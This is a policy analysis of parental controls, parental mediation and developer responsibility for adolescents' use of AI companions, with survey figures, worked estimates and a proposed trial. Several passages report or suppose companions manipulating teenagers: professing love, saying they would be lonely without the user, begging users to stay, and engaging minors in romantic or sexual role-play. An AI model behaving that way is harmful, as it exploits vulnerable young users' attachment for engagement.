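An alert can also go to the wrong parent. One of the Institute's imaginary teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have put a real girl in her situation in more danger. Because a teenager can link to only one parent, she would have to choose someone safe before anything went wrong, or not link at all. OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact for emergencies. Letting teenagers name one too, perhaps an aunt or a school counsellor, would help those who can't rely on their parents.

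### How many families use such controls

Parents have often not used the controls that companies or governments gave them. The V-chip, which the United States required in most new televisions from 2000, lets parents block programmes according to their rating. In a 2004 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, 15% of parents said they had used it. Many who had bought a new television didn't know it had a V-chip. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center gave 110 families a television with a V-chip, and about a year later fewer than one in ten were using the chip.

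Social media companies have also had trouble getting families to use parental controls. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on by the end of 2022, and that few of the parents supervising them had changed any settings. That same month Evan Spiegel, who runs Snapchat's parent company, told a US Senate hearing that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the country, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's.

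These figures are several years old, and parents may worry more about chatbots than they did about Snapchat. But linking accounts on ChatGPT takes much the same effort, and the parent must also know that the teenager uses it. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety programme, published notes from an April 2026 session with OpenAI that include the phrase "good engagement from families". That could mean 2% or 40%, so it doesn't show how many teenagers the alerts cover. At Snapchat's rate, the 7,000 correct alerts in the invented example would fall to 140.

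Controls reach far more teenagers when they are on by default. Instagram began placing teenagers in restricted accounts automatically in 2024 and required under-16s to get a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta said the following year that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the restrictions. That figure leaves out teenagers who lied about their age, but it is still far higher than the 10% or fewer whose families had turned on supervision.

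OpenAI similarly turns on its filter for sensitive content by default when a teenager gives their real age. It can't turn on alerts by default, because it doesn't know whom to contact until a parent and teenager link their accounts. But it could ask every new teenage user to invite a parent before the first chat, when most have nothing to hide yet.

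## Which adolescents are reached, and how much harm that could prevent

Parental controls, rules and conversations protect only the adolescents whose parents use them, so the total harm they prevent depends on how much of it would otherwise fall on those adolescents. If most of the harm falls on adolescents whose parents do nothing about AI companions, parents will prevent little of it, however well their efforts work in other homes.

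### Which parents mediate

Parents who dislike a medium tend to restrict it, and parents who are closely involved with their children tend to talk to them about it. A meta-analysis of 32 studies published between 1992 and 2019, with more than 21,000 participants, found that dislike was the main predictor of restriction and involvement was the main predictor of talk. Both links were weak, with correlations of about .16. Among adolescents, the correlation between involvement and talk was .23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in how much parents talk. Demographic characteristics predicted restriction and talk even less well.

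Disapproval probably prompts fewer rules about companions than about television, because parents can't disapprove of apps they have never heard of. Parents also restrict older children less, particularly over video games (r = −.24). If they treat companions the same way, rules will be rarest for 16- and 17-year-olds, who use chatbots more than younger adolescents.

Parents don't seem to talk with their children less about AI as the children get older. In Common Sense Media's 2026 census, 57% of 13- to 17-year-olds said a parent had talked with them about using AI safely, compared with 53% of 9- to 12-year-olds. The figure was 59% among AI users and 36% among non-users, perhaps because parents raise the subject once they see their child using AI.

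Richer parents seem to supervise more. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, found that 23% of parents in the highest socio-economic group managed their children's online behaviour, compared with 11% in the lowest. Time, technical skill and language probably explain part of such gaps. A parent who works nights can't collect phones at bedtime, and one who doesn't read English may not understand a chat log or an alert. Surveys can also miss these families. McBain and colleagues, for example, surveyed young people only in English.

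However, richer parents don't necessarily have better relationships with their children. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parenting is the key to adolescent mental health* uses Gallup survey data to link parenting style and relationship quality to adolescents' mental health. Parents with more money or education did not score better on these measures. In US government data from 1997 and 1998, education explained less than 1% of the variation in similar measures. Political views mattered more, and conservative parents were the most likely to use the practices associated with good mental health.

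These findings are compatible, because a parent can be warm and attentive without using parental controls. Warmth is also more strongly linked than restriction to lower levels of problematic internet use. Poorer adolescents may therefore be less exposed to harm than the income gap in supervision suggests, provided that warmth also protects them from harmful AI companion relationships.

### Who forms intense companion relationships

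Lonely adolescents use AI more often and are more likely to use it for support. In the census, 54% of daily AI users aged 9 to 17 felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Among AI users, 45% of the lonelier ones had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of the others.

The largest study of who turns to AI for support comes from England. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, surveyed 24,132 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 18. Only 2.7% had used AI for mental health support in the past year. The study estimated how much each characteristic raised the odds of such use, holding the others constant:

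| Characteristic | Odds compared with the reference group |
|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British (compared with white) | 3.27 times |
| Trans or gender diverse | 2.24 times |
| Often short of food | 1.87 times |
| Often lonely | 1.58 times |
| Depression and anxiety one standard deviation higher | 1.46 times |
| Has ever self-harmed | 1.39 times |

Odds ratios multiply in this kind of model, so a pupil who is often lonely, has self-harmed and scores one standard deviation higher for depression and anxiety would have about 3.2 times the odds of an otherwise similar pupil (1.58 × 1.39 × 1.46). If the other pupil has a 2% chance of using AI for support, this one has about a 6% chance. Most such pupils therefore don't use it, and a parent would usually be wrong to assume that an unhappy teenager does.

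The 2.7% figure is probably too low for today. The pupils answered in early 2025, and the question listed AI among many other sources of mental health support, so some may not have counted chatting with an AI about a bad day. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites an American survey in which 18% of teenagers used AI for personal and relational support.

Evidence on neurodivergence is mixed. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) studied British children aged 9 to 17 and classed them as vulnerable if they had special educational needs or a physical or mental condition requiring professional help. According to The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI*, these children used dedicated companion apps far more than others, and 23% of those who used chatbots did so because they had nobody else to talk to. But the English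 study also tested neurodivergence and did not list it among the characteristics that clearly raised the odds. Perhaps loneliness explains much of the difference, or perhaps neurodivergent adolescents prefer companion apps to asking ChatGPT for mental health support.

These figures don't measure how intense a relationship is. The research company Surgo Health came closer when it surveyed 1,340 Americans aged 13 to 24 and sorted them by how they used AI. It called one group "emotionally entangled superusers", meaning emotionally vulnerable young people who turned to AI for connection when they lacked support offline. Respondents who had been bullied were 3.6 times more likely to be in this group, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*.

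The categories in The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) add up to 100% only if the 9% in this group is a share of everyone surveyed, including the 22% who had never used AI or didn't know what it was. The group would then be about 12% of young people who use AI (9 ÷ 78), rather than the 9% that MindSite News reports.

Another 32% of those surveyed had good support from family, school and community and limited their involvement with AI. Mental health varied widely among young people who used AI equally often, so hours of use alone are a poor guide to who needs help. The survey can't show that family support caused the healthier use, but its results are consistent with the study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression came before dependence on AI.

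### When the parent is part of the problem

Some adolescents turn to AI because of how their parents treat them. Surgo Health's most entangled users included young people who felt put down by their parents or had experienced violence at home. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, the study of 1,589 Chinese students mentioned earlier, found a correlation of .21 between emotional mistreatment by caregivers and emotional dependence on AI, which fell to .16 after the researchers accounted for anxiety, exercise and family background. Most of the variation in dependence has other sources, and the measure of mistreatment had only four questions, two of them about neglect rather than abuse.

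Adolescents can prefer a chatbot even when their family isn't abusive. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot scored about half a standard deviation lower on family relationships than those who preferred the plain one. Parents rated these relationships, so the gap doesn't just reflect unhappy adolescents describing everything negatively.

Adolescents may also seek help from AI because their parents didn't support them. In *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, MacPhee and Sgaier report that young people in the Surgo Health survey were two to three times more likely to use AI for their mental health if their caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or if they hadn't known professional help was possible. Of those who used it this way, 65% said they had nobody they trusted to confide in. Some of these respondents were in their twenties, but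 parents often control younger adolescents' access to therapists.

In such homes, low coverage isn't the only problem, because persuading a parent who mistreats a teenager to monitor more could increase the harm.

Other adults are already in contact with many of these adolescents. In the English study, 46% of pupils who had used AI for mental health support had also used formal services in the past year, and only 8% had used no other source of support. Going by McBain and colleagues' figures, about three in ten Americans aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months. Doctors and counsellors could ask these young people about chatbots without involving a parent who might make things worse.

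High-risk adolescents may get as much parental attention as others, or more, because parents often react when they see a problem, as the Dutch parents did when their children's social media use got worse. No study has compared how often parents mediate companion use for high-risk adolescents and for others. Parents may also reach both groups equally often but reach high-risk adolescents too late.

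### How to calculate the prevented fraction

The prevented fraction is the share of all harm that a measure stops. For parental mediation, it depends on how much of the harm falls on adolescents whose parents mediate and on how much of that harm the mediation removes:

prevented fraction = harm-weighted coverage × effectiveness

Coverage is the share of adolescents whose parents mediate, meaning they do something about companion use. Harm-weighted coverage is the sum of each group's coverage multiplied by its share of the harm that would occur if no parents mediated. Effectiveness is the proportion by which mediation reduces harm in families where parents mediate.

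In a hypothetical example, one fifth of adolescents experience 60% of the harm. Parental mediation reaches 10% of this high-risk group and 40% of the other adolescents.

- average coverage: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 40% = 34%
- harm-weighted coverage: 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 40% = 22%

If mediation halves the harm wherever parents use it, it prevents 11% of the total (22% × 0.5). Using average coverage instead would give 17%, which overestimates the benefit by more than half.

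In this example, high-risk adolescents experience three times the overall average harm (60% ÷ 20%), while the others average half of it (40% ÷ 80%). Helping one more high-risk family therefore prevents as much harm as helping six others, if mediation works equally well in both groups. A campaign that reaches 200,000 high-risk families could prevent more harm than one that reaches a million families who already talk openly.

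### A cautious and a favourable scenario

For real companions, some inputs come from surveys, some from older media, and some are guesses. The last column below shows how much harm parents would prevent if only that row's input changed from its cautious to its favourable value.

| Input | Cautious | Favourable | Where it comes from | Harm prevented if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adolescents at high risk | 10% | 10% | Measured, at ages 13–24 | No change |
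| Share of all harm they carry | 60% | 40% | Assumed | 1.7% |
| Average coverage | 20% | 57% | Measured, but only for talk | 4.2% |
| Coverage of high-risk adolescents compared with others | Half | Equal | Half: borrowed from older media; equal: assumed | 2.0% |
| Effectiveness | 10% | 30% | Borrowed from older media | 4.4% |

The 10% at high risk is Surgo Health's figure of 9%, rounded up. The cautious value for average coverage is the share of parents who had recently discussed appropriate AI use with their child, roughly one in five. The favourable value is the share of teenagers in the census who said a parent had ever talked about AI safety, which was 57%. That figure is generous because a single talk about fake news would count towards it. But both shares leave out parents who only set rules, which biases both figures downward. The cautious ratio of one half comes from the gap between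 richer and poorer British parents, which may not match the gap between low- and high-risk families.

The effectiveness values assume that the pooled correlations described earlier are entirely causal. If so, restriction would reduce bad outcomes by about 11%, rounded here to 10%. The favourable value of about 30% assumes that mediation protects adolescents as much as parental warmth appears to. Neither figure comes from research on AI companions.

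In the cautious scenario, parents mediate for about 10.5% of high-risk adolescents and 21% of the others, which gives an average of 20%:

- harm-weighted coverage: 0.60 × 10.5% + 0.40 × 21% ≈ 14.7%
- prevented fraction: 14.7% × 0.10 ≈ 1.5%

In the favourable scenario, parents reach both groups equally, so it doesn't matter how the harm is distributed:

- prevented fraction: 57% × 0.30 ≈ 17%

The result is most sensitive to effectiveness, closely followed by average coverage. A survey could measure coverage accurately within months, but effectiveness could lie well outside the range in the table. If mediation halved harm, the result would be 28.5% in the favourable scenario, and if it did nothing, the result would be zero in both scenarios.

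Effectiveness may also differ between families. Suppose everything in the favourable scenario holds except that mediation increases harm by 10% among high-risk adolescents, because their parents handle it badly. The prevented fraction then falls from 17% to about 8%:

0.60 × 57% × 0.30 − 0.40 × 57% × 0.10 ≈ 8%

Low coverage in difficult homes limits the benefit, but clumsy mediation there can cancel much of what other parents achieve.

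A single figure for "harm" also hides large differences between types of harm. Parents can enforce a bedtime without knowing what a companion is, so coverage for lost sleep could be much higher than for dependence. Coverage is probably much lower for a suicidal crisis that only an alert would reveal. If one family in ten links accounts and half of the alerts work, only 5% of the parents concerned would receive one, so even perfect responses could prevent no more than 5% of such crises. One in ten is about the highest rate that Social Media Today reports for parental supervision on Instagram in 2022.

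### A trial that would replace the assumptions

Researchers could measure effectiveness by randomly choosing which parents get help with mediation. They wouldn't have to give any adolescent an AI companion, which would be hard to justify. The families would include many adolescents who already use companions, and half would be at high risk because of loneliness, depression or heavy companion use. Schools and mental health services would be better places to recruit families than online panels, which mostly attract parents who already answer surveys.

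The researchers would divide the families at random into four groups:

| | No coaching in conversation | Coaching in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **No new rules** | General advice on an unrelated subject | Parents practise asking about companions supportively |
| **New rules** | Phones stay out of bedrooms at night and parents approve new apps | Both |

This design tests both rules and conversation, and whether a rule works better when parents explain it well. Adolescents would report dependence, distress, time with other people and how much they tell their parents, and their parents wouldn't see the answers. Phone records, with the adolescents' consent, would show whether use fell or just moved to another app. Follow-up should last at least a year, because backlash or secrecy might take months to appear.

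The average result of a trial with adolescents wouldn't be enough. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that in the three-week companion trial with adults, which found no overall effect, participants who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human. Those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with people. A trial with adolescents should therefore measure their wish for connection at the start and plan in advance to analyse high-risk families separately.

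It would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each side of a comparison needs about:

15.7 ÷ d²

A correlation of .06 corresponds to a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations, so a study needs about 1,090 families in each group, or 2,180 in total. It can use the same families for the questions about rules and about conversation. Testing whether mediation works differently in high-risk families takes about four times as many families if the effect differs by 0.12 standard deviations between high-risk and other families.

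The main analysis should compare all the families in each group, including those who ignored the advice, because dropping them would leave only the most determined parents. Researchers can then estimate the effect in families that changed their behaviour because of the programme:

effect of mediation = difference in harm between groups ÷ difference in the share of parents who mediate

If the programme lowers average harm by 0.05 standard deviations and raises the share of parents who mediate from 20% to 60%, mediation reduces harm by an estimated 0.125 standard deviations (0.05 ÷ 0.40). This assumes that the programme affects adolescents only through mediation. The assumption would fail if the coaching also made parents warmer in general and that warmth itself reduced harm.

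Researchers can't learn from volunteers how many parents would take part if a programme were open to everyone. To find out, they could offer it to all parents at randomly chosen schools, then survey every pupil at schools with and without the offer, including pupils whose parents never replied. Comparing the two groups of schools would directly show how much harm the offer prevented.

Such a trial would need far more pupils, because families who ignore the offer dilute its effect. If the offer raised the share of parents who mediate by 40 percentage points, a difference of 0.12 would shrink to about 0.05, and the trial would need roughly 13,600 pupils. It would need even more because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. A trial on this scale is difficult but possible. The English survey reached 24,132 pupils in one round, partly because under-16s could take part unless their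 parents objected.

Pupils would need a way to get help without going through their parents, and researchers would need a plan for anyone who reported abuse or suicidal thoughts. Coaching should stop if it appears to be putting an adolescent in danger at home.

Even this trial couldn't measure the rarest harms. If 1% of adolescents had a companion-related suicidal crisis each year and mediation prevented a tenth of them, researchers would need almost 300,000 adolescents to detect the difference reliably. They would have to rely instead on tests of alerts and on studies of individual crises, including what the parents knew and when.

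## Whether relying on parents shifts responsibility away from developers

Even in the favourable scenario, parents would prevent only about a sixth of the harm from AI companions. Some campaigners argue that relying on parents also lets developers avoid a job they could do far better than parents can. Others reply that no company can replace a parent. The two sides often mean different things by "responsibility". A developer's duty isn't reduced because a parent has one too, but the work of preventing harm can shift to parents, along with the blame when it fails.

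### Four senses of responsibility

Johnson, in *Responsibility*, explains that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four kinds of responsibility with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night and lost his ship. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety (role responsibility), and by drinking he became responsible for the wreck (causal). Doctors thought he was sane and so responsible for his actions (capacity), and a court held him responsible for the deaths (liability).

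Hart used "capacity" to mean a sound mind, which is rarely in dispute between parents and companies. The power to prevent harm matters more here, so the table below uses it instead of capacity. It applies the four senses to an invented case in which an AI companion tells a 14-year-old every night that it would be lonely without her, and she stops seeing her friends.

| Sense | Developer | Parent |
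|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Built the software that writes the messages | Usually had no part in the messages |
| Being able to prevent it | Can stop the companion from claiming to be lonely | Can limit its use, after finding out about it |
| Owing a duty | Should offer a reasonably safe product | Should look after the child |
| Being liable | May have to pay compensation or a fine | May have to answer for neglect |

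A person can be responsible in one sense and not another. Johnson's example is a driver who has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and causes a crash, but doesn't deserve blame. Parents who had never heard of their daughter's AI companion didn't cause its messages and couldn't have stopped them, but they still had a duty to ask why she no longer went out.

#### Why one duty doesn't cancel another

Parents can take on responsibility without reducing what companies owe, although people often talk as if there were a fixed amount to divide between them. Suppose a manufacturer sells a swimming pool gate that doesn't latch, and a father leaves a toddler alone beside it. The father was careless, but the manufacturer still owed a working gate to every family that bought one, including those with careless fathers.

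Compensation for a loss has a fixed total, so any share attributed to the parents reduces what the company pays. If a court sets a family's loss at $1 million and attributes 20% of it to the parents, the company pays $800,000. Companies therefore have a financial reason to emphasize what parents failed to do, even though that failure doesn't change the company's own duty.

A better objection is that one party's duties can depend on what others will reliably do. A company that makes kitchen knives needn't blunt them, because parents can see the knives and keep them out of reach. But a developer can't reasonably count on parents to supervise conversations that most of them never see, particularly if it knows from its own records that few parents have linked their accounts.

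### The argument that responsibility shifts

The case against relying on parents has four premises:

1. Developers control how a companion behaves and can see its conversations.
2. They profit when adolescents use it more.
3. Parents know too little about the conversations, and control too little of the access, to prevent most of the harm.
4. Optional tools let a company point to the parent who didn't use them.

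If all four are true, relying on parents leaves the protection of adolescents to people who mostly can't provide it and gives the companies an excuse. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, makes a similar argument about social media. It says that features designed to capture children's attention have made companies rich and left parents "to shoulder the blame for a problem they cannot solve".

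The argument also assumes that the job of protecting adolescents should go to whoever can do it best, and there are economic and sociological reasons for thinking so.

#### The party who can avoid harm most cheaply

The economic reason comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions rather than try to prevent every accident. One way to do this, as Manta explains in *Best Cost Avoider*, is to make the party that can avoid accidents most cheaply (the "cheapest cost avoider") pay for them. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

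American courts already had a rule for judging carelessness, named after the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed that a court should decide only which party was better placed to weigh the likely harm against the cost of preventing it, and to act on the result. A developer can compare two versions of a companion across millions of conversations, while a parent sees only their own child, often after the harm has begun.

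Suppose a million adolescents use a companion that professes love to them. The developer could stop this for $5 million a year, or each family could spend five hours a year checking the chats, with a parent's time valued at $15 an hour:

1,000,000 × 5 × $15 = $75 million

The developer's precaution is 15 times cheaper, and it also covers families who would never check. These figures are invented, and a full comparison would count anything adolescents lose by the change. But the developer will usually have the advantage, because it makes the change once while families repeat their checks a million times.

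That advantage doesn't extend to every harm:

| Harm | Who can probably prevent it more cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Companion professes love or begs the user to stay | Developer | One change reaches every account |
| Sexual role-play | Developer | A filter on the phone can't separate it from homework help |
| Dangerous reply in a crisis | Developer | Nobody else can act before the adolescent reads it |
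| Lost sleep | Parent | A phone left in the kitchen stops every app at once |
| Having nobody else to confide in | Parent or another trusted adult | Software can't invite a friend round |

#### Passing public risks to individuals

Sociologists call the transfer of duties from the state to citizens and private organisations "responsibilization". *Online Age Verification* gives the example of the British government's "Big Society" project of 2010 to 2015, which encouraged people to do more for their communities. Local government published advice on how residents could help reduce crime, which would also have reduced the police's workload. Governments may transfer duties because they lack money or staff, but present the transfer as civic duty.

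Prior and Renaud (2023) argue in *Who Is Best Placed to Support Cyber Responsibilized UK Parents?* that passing a risk to individuals is viable if managing it takes only skills that everyone has, and if one person's failure doesn't harm others in the community. They conclude that cybersecurity meets neither condition, although British parents willingly accept the job of teaching it to their children.

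AI companions don't seem to meet the conditions either. Anyone can take a phone out of a bedroom, but few people can tell from a chat log whether a teenager is writing romantic fiction or has come to depend on the relationship. The adolescent suffers most when a parent misjudges this.

Parents who accept a responsibility they can't meet may blame themselves when things go badly. *Social Implications of Weight Bias Internalisation* describes this in food policy, where blame can shift from governments and industry to parents, who then feel ashamed. The comparison with AI companions is imperfect, because developers make the product that does the harm, whereas governments mostly fail to prevent poor diets. If anything, this difference makes shifting blame to parents harder to justify for companions.

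### How well the premises hold up

#### Developers' control and knowledge

Developers control how companions behave. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes internal Meta documents, obtained by Reuters, which suggest that the company's guidelines allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said that the examples Reuters reported were inaccurate and that it had removed them. Such guidelines can affect every child who uses the product, and parents could not have read them because they were internal.

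Developers have less control on services where users write their own characters, but parents are no better informed there. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), parents and experts interviewed about Character.AI conversations complained that they couldn't see the instructions behind a character, so neither they nor the teenager knew where it was meant to lead the conversation.

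Developers can also scan conversations as they happen, as OpenAI does for its alerts. Parent Zone's *The internet isn't a playground* similarly argues that online platforms in general have supervisors, unlike a playground. But a developer sees only the chat, so it knows what the companion writes but only part of what is happening to the adolescent. It may not know, for example, that the teenager's grandmother died last week or that the "boyfriend" in a story is invented.

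#### Profit from engagement

Adolescent users are financially valuable to these companies. When Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to under-18s, SiliconANGLE (2025) put the loss at about 10% of the company's 20 million users. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* noted that advertisers could lose access to a young audience with a lot of spending potential.

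More use doesn't always mean more profit. A company that charges a flat subscription pays for the computing behind every message, so its heaviest users can be its least profitable. Scandals also cost money. Character.AI gave up its teenage users under pressure from regulators and families, which shows that such pressure can outweigh a company's motive to keep teenagers talking.

#### Parents' lack of knowledge and control

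At least one in five teenagers who use chatbots has a parent who doesn't know they do, and adolescents can get round most rules by using a browser or a school laptop. *Parental Media Literacy*, research for the UK government, found that parents knew about many online risks but often felt ill-equipped to deal with them, and thought schools and platforms should share the job.

This premise is most convincing for harms that are visible only in the chat log. It does not hold for all harms, though, because parents can enforce a bedtime, approve new apps and notice that a child has stopped eating.

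#### Optional tools as an excuse

Parental controls give a company an excuse only if people blame parents for not using them, which they sometimes do. The Family Online Safety Institute found in a 2025 survey that almost half of parents didn't use parental controls on their children's devices. According to QOSHE's *Protecting kids online* (2025), the institute thought parents felt overwhelmed and recommended that they educate themselves as a first step. It could just as reasonably have concluded that controls parents find overwhelming need a better design.

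### The case for relying on parents

People who defend a large role for parents have good reasons to distrust a system in which a few developers decide what every teenager may talk about, and not all of them want to protect companies.

#### Parents know the child

Parents have knowledge of their child that a developer writing rules for millions of strangers doesn't have, such as whether a 15-year-old is grieving, gullible or just fond of vampire stories. The Children's Commissioner for England writes that being a parent can't be "outsourced" and that the only clear guidance is often a parent's own gut instinct. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) quotes Dr Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, as saying that trusted adults should thoroughly supervise and discuss young people's experiences with AI.

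Knowing the child is most useful for choosing a response, such as banning the companion, talking about it or finding a counsellor. It doesn't help a parent who doesn't know there is a problem. It also matters little for the worst content, since a developer doesn't need to know a particular 13-year-old to know that the child shouldn't receive a suicide plan. The Commissioner calls parental controls complicated and time-consuming, so she doesn't seem to think parental instinct is enough.

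#### Families' values differ

Some parents would let a 15-year-old flirt with a chatbot and others would forbid it. Yu and colleagues showed excerpts from young people's real Character.AI conversations to eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Twelve participants thought romantic conversations could sometimes be acceptable, for example as practice for real relationships, and six thought they were never acceptable for under-18s. One mother objected, mainly on moral grounds, to a scene that she felt made casual sex seem normal. Another participant blocked some things and permitted others, but was happy for a neighbour to allow no access at all.

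A single default can't suit all these families. But the participants agreed strongly that sexually explicit conversations were wrong for all minors, and they were alarmed by adult characters who romanced teenagers. Developers could set minimum protections for all minors and leave the rest to parents. The parents in the study wanted something like this, with several levels of permission and concrete examples of each, such as hand-holding at the lowest level. A study of 21 volunteers can't show how many families would agree on the minimum, but few parents seem likely to ask for less.

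#### Limits restrict speech and private help-seeking

Adolescents have a right to read, write and ask questions, and some need to do so without their parents finding out. Participants in the same study valued companions as a private outlet for worries about friends, gender identity or sexual orientation. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, quoted on an LSE blog, says that a child's privacy online may be vital when the parents are a threat. A cautious developer could respond to public pressure by preventing its companions from discussing sex or self-harm with anyone under 18, which would leave these adolescents with nobody to ask.

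This is a good argument against crude defaults, but it applies more strongly to parental monitoring. A developer can stop a companion from claiming to be in love without limiting what the teenager can ask about or showing anyone what they wrote, whereas a parent who reads the log sees the whole conversation.

Some limits restrict expression. OpenAI's rules for under-18s exclude first-person sexual or violent role-play even when it isn't graphic, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. That would keep a 17-year-old from playing a knight in a sword fight, probably for little gain in safety.

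#### Age assurance costs privacy

A developer can't apply special rules to teenagers without working out who they are. Character.AI planned to use its own age-checking tool and outside services such as Persona, and to fall back on facial recognition or government identity documents if those weren't enough, as TechBriefly (2025) reported. Adults would pay part of this cost. If 18 million of Character.AI's 20 million users were adults and the first check wrongly flagged 5% of them, 900,000 adults would have to prove their age:

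18,000,000 × 0.05 = 900,000

Someone who has spent months confiding in a chatbot may be especially reluctant to attach a passport to the account.

Parental controls share the problems of age checks, because a company has to link a named adult to a named child, and a teenager can escape the controls by claiming to be 25. A developer could reduce the need for age checks by making a feature safer for everybody. For example, if a companion never told any user that it would be lonely without them, the company wouldn't need to check ages to protect teenagers from that message. Some adults would object to losing features, as many Replika users did when they lost erotic role-play, so this works best for manipulative features that few people would choose if asked.

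#### Controls can add to safe design

A chatbot can have safe defaults and also let parents set quiet hours, just as a car has both brakes and seat belts. Critics of relying on parents can accept this, and object only when parental controls replace safe design. A simple test for that is whether the product would still be acceptable for a teenager whose parents did nothing.

OpenAI has adopted almost exactly this standard. Ann O'Leary, its head of global policy, said the company wanted ChatGPT for Teens to be safe "even if you don't use parental controls", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*.

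### Whether a shift happens in practice

OpenAI publicly places responsibility on AI companies rather than parents. Its head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, said that AI tools "need to be by default safe", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. In a European policy paper, OpenAI even asks lawmakers to require AI providers to offer age-appropriate versions and reduce risks to minors.

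Statements like these are easy to make, and a company facing lawsuits and new laws has a strong incentive to make them. So (2026) reports in *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* that Meetali Jain, who runs the campaign group Tech Justice Law, responded to the launch by saying that nobody could hold OpenAI to its word if it policed itself. Still, the company's statements give critics a standard to use against it later.

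Other companies and employees are more ambivalent about their responsibility. In *Online Safety When Considering Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content*, a focus group study, social media professionals accepted that their rules shaped behaviour online, but one protested that "we're not a medical company". When Meta faced criticism over its chatbots in 2025, it promised, among other things, to let parents block them. That left parents to fix something Meta had built, although Meta later suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether.

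Default settings are more informative than company statements because they determine what happens when a parent does nothing. ChatGPT's default filter for teenagers is consistent with OpenAI's promise on sensitive content, but limiting time and attachment depends more on families, who have to change the settings themselves. Torney and Radesky found in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a teenager could also make ChatGPT's style warmer and more enthusiastic, even with parental controls active.

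Controls could also make parents less watchful. Torney and Radesky warn that unreliable alerts may create a false sense of safety, and the Youth AI Safety Institute has the same worry about ChatGPT's safeguards in general. Suppose a parent would notice 40% of crises unaided, but only 20% after deciding that the alerts will do the job. If the alerts independently catch 20%, the parent now learns of fewer crises than before:

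1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%

If the alerts catch half of all crises, the figure rises to 60% (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), so parents relaxing does harm only when the alerts are poor. Nobody seems to have measured whether parents relax. Surveying them before and after they link accounts could show this.

The evidence that relying on parents shifts responsibility away from developers is therefore mixed. OpenAI has taken on more of the work of protecting adolescents since 2025. The clearest sign of a shift is that it still leaves some of that work to settings that most families will probably never open.

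### What only a developer can do

A parent can delete an app or dispute its messages but, unlike the developer, can't change what it writes. Two developers have tried very different ways of protecting minors.

#### Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. It first limited these users to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters and read their old chats.

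The company said it had received questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Filters and alerts deal mainly with content, so if the relationship itself can do harm, blocking bad messages won't be enough, and the company has to change or withdraw the product.

Character.AI's withdrawal applied even to teenagers whose parents had never heard of the service, and no parental control could reach them. Suppose the company's age checks found 70% of its under-18 users, and half of those moved to an equally harmful companion. Harmful use among the service's teenagers would fall by 35% (0.7 × 0.5). If the company had not withdrawn, but one family in ten had blocked the service completely and no teenager had switched, harmful use would fall by 10%. The real rates are unknown, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It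 Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that the age checks raised questions from the start.

A ban on this scale also has the same faults as a parent's ban. Jain called it a "good first step", but told Nolan that Character.AI hadn't addressed the psychological effect of cutting off young people who had come to depend on its characters. She also objected that the features which encourage dependence remained for adults. Shrinking the limits over four weeks was gentler than deleting an app overnight, but Character.AI could not sit with distressed teenagers afterwards, as a parent can.

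#### OpenAI's rules on romance and dependence

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and tried to change how the chatbot behaves with them. In December 2025, the company added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should act. Under these principles, the model was to put teenagers' safety first, encourage support from real people, neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults, and be clear about what to expect.

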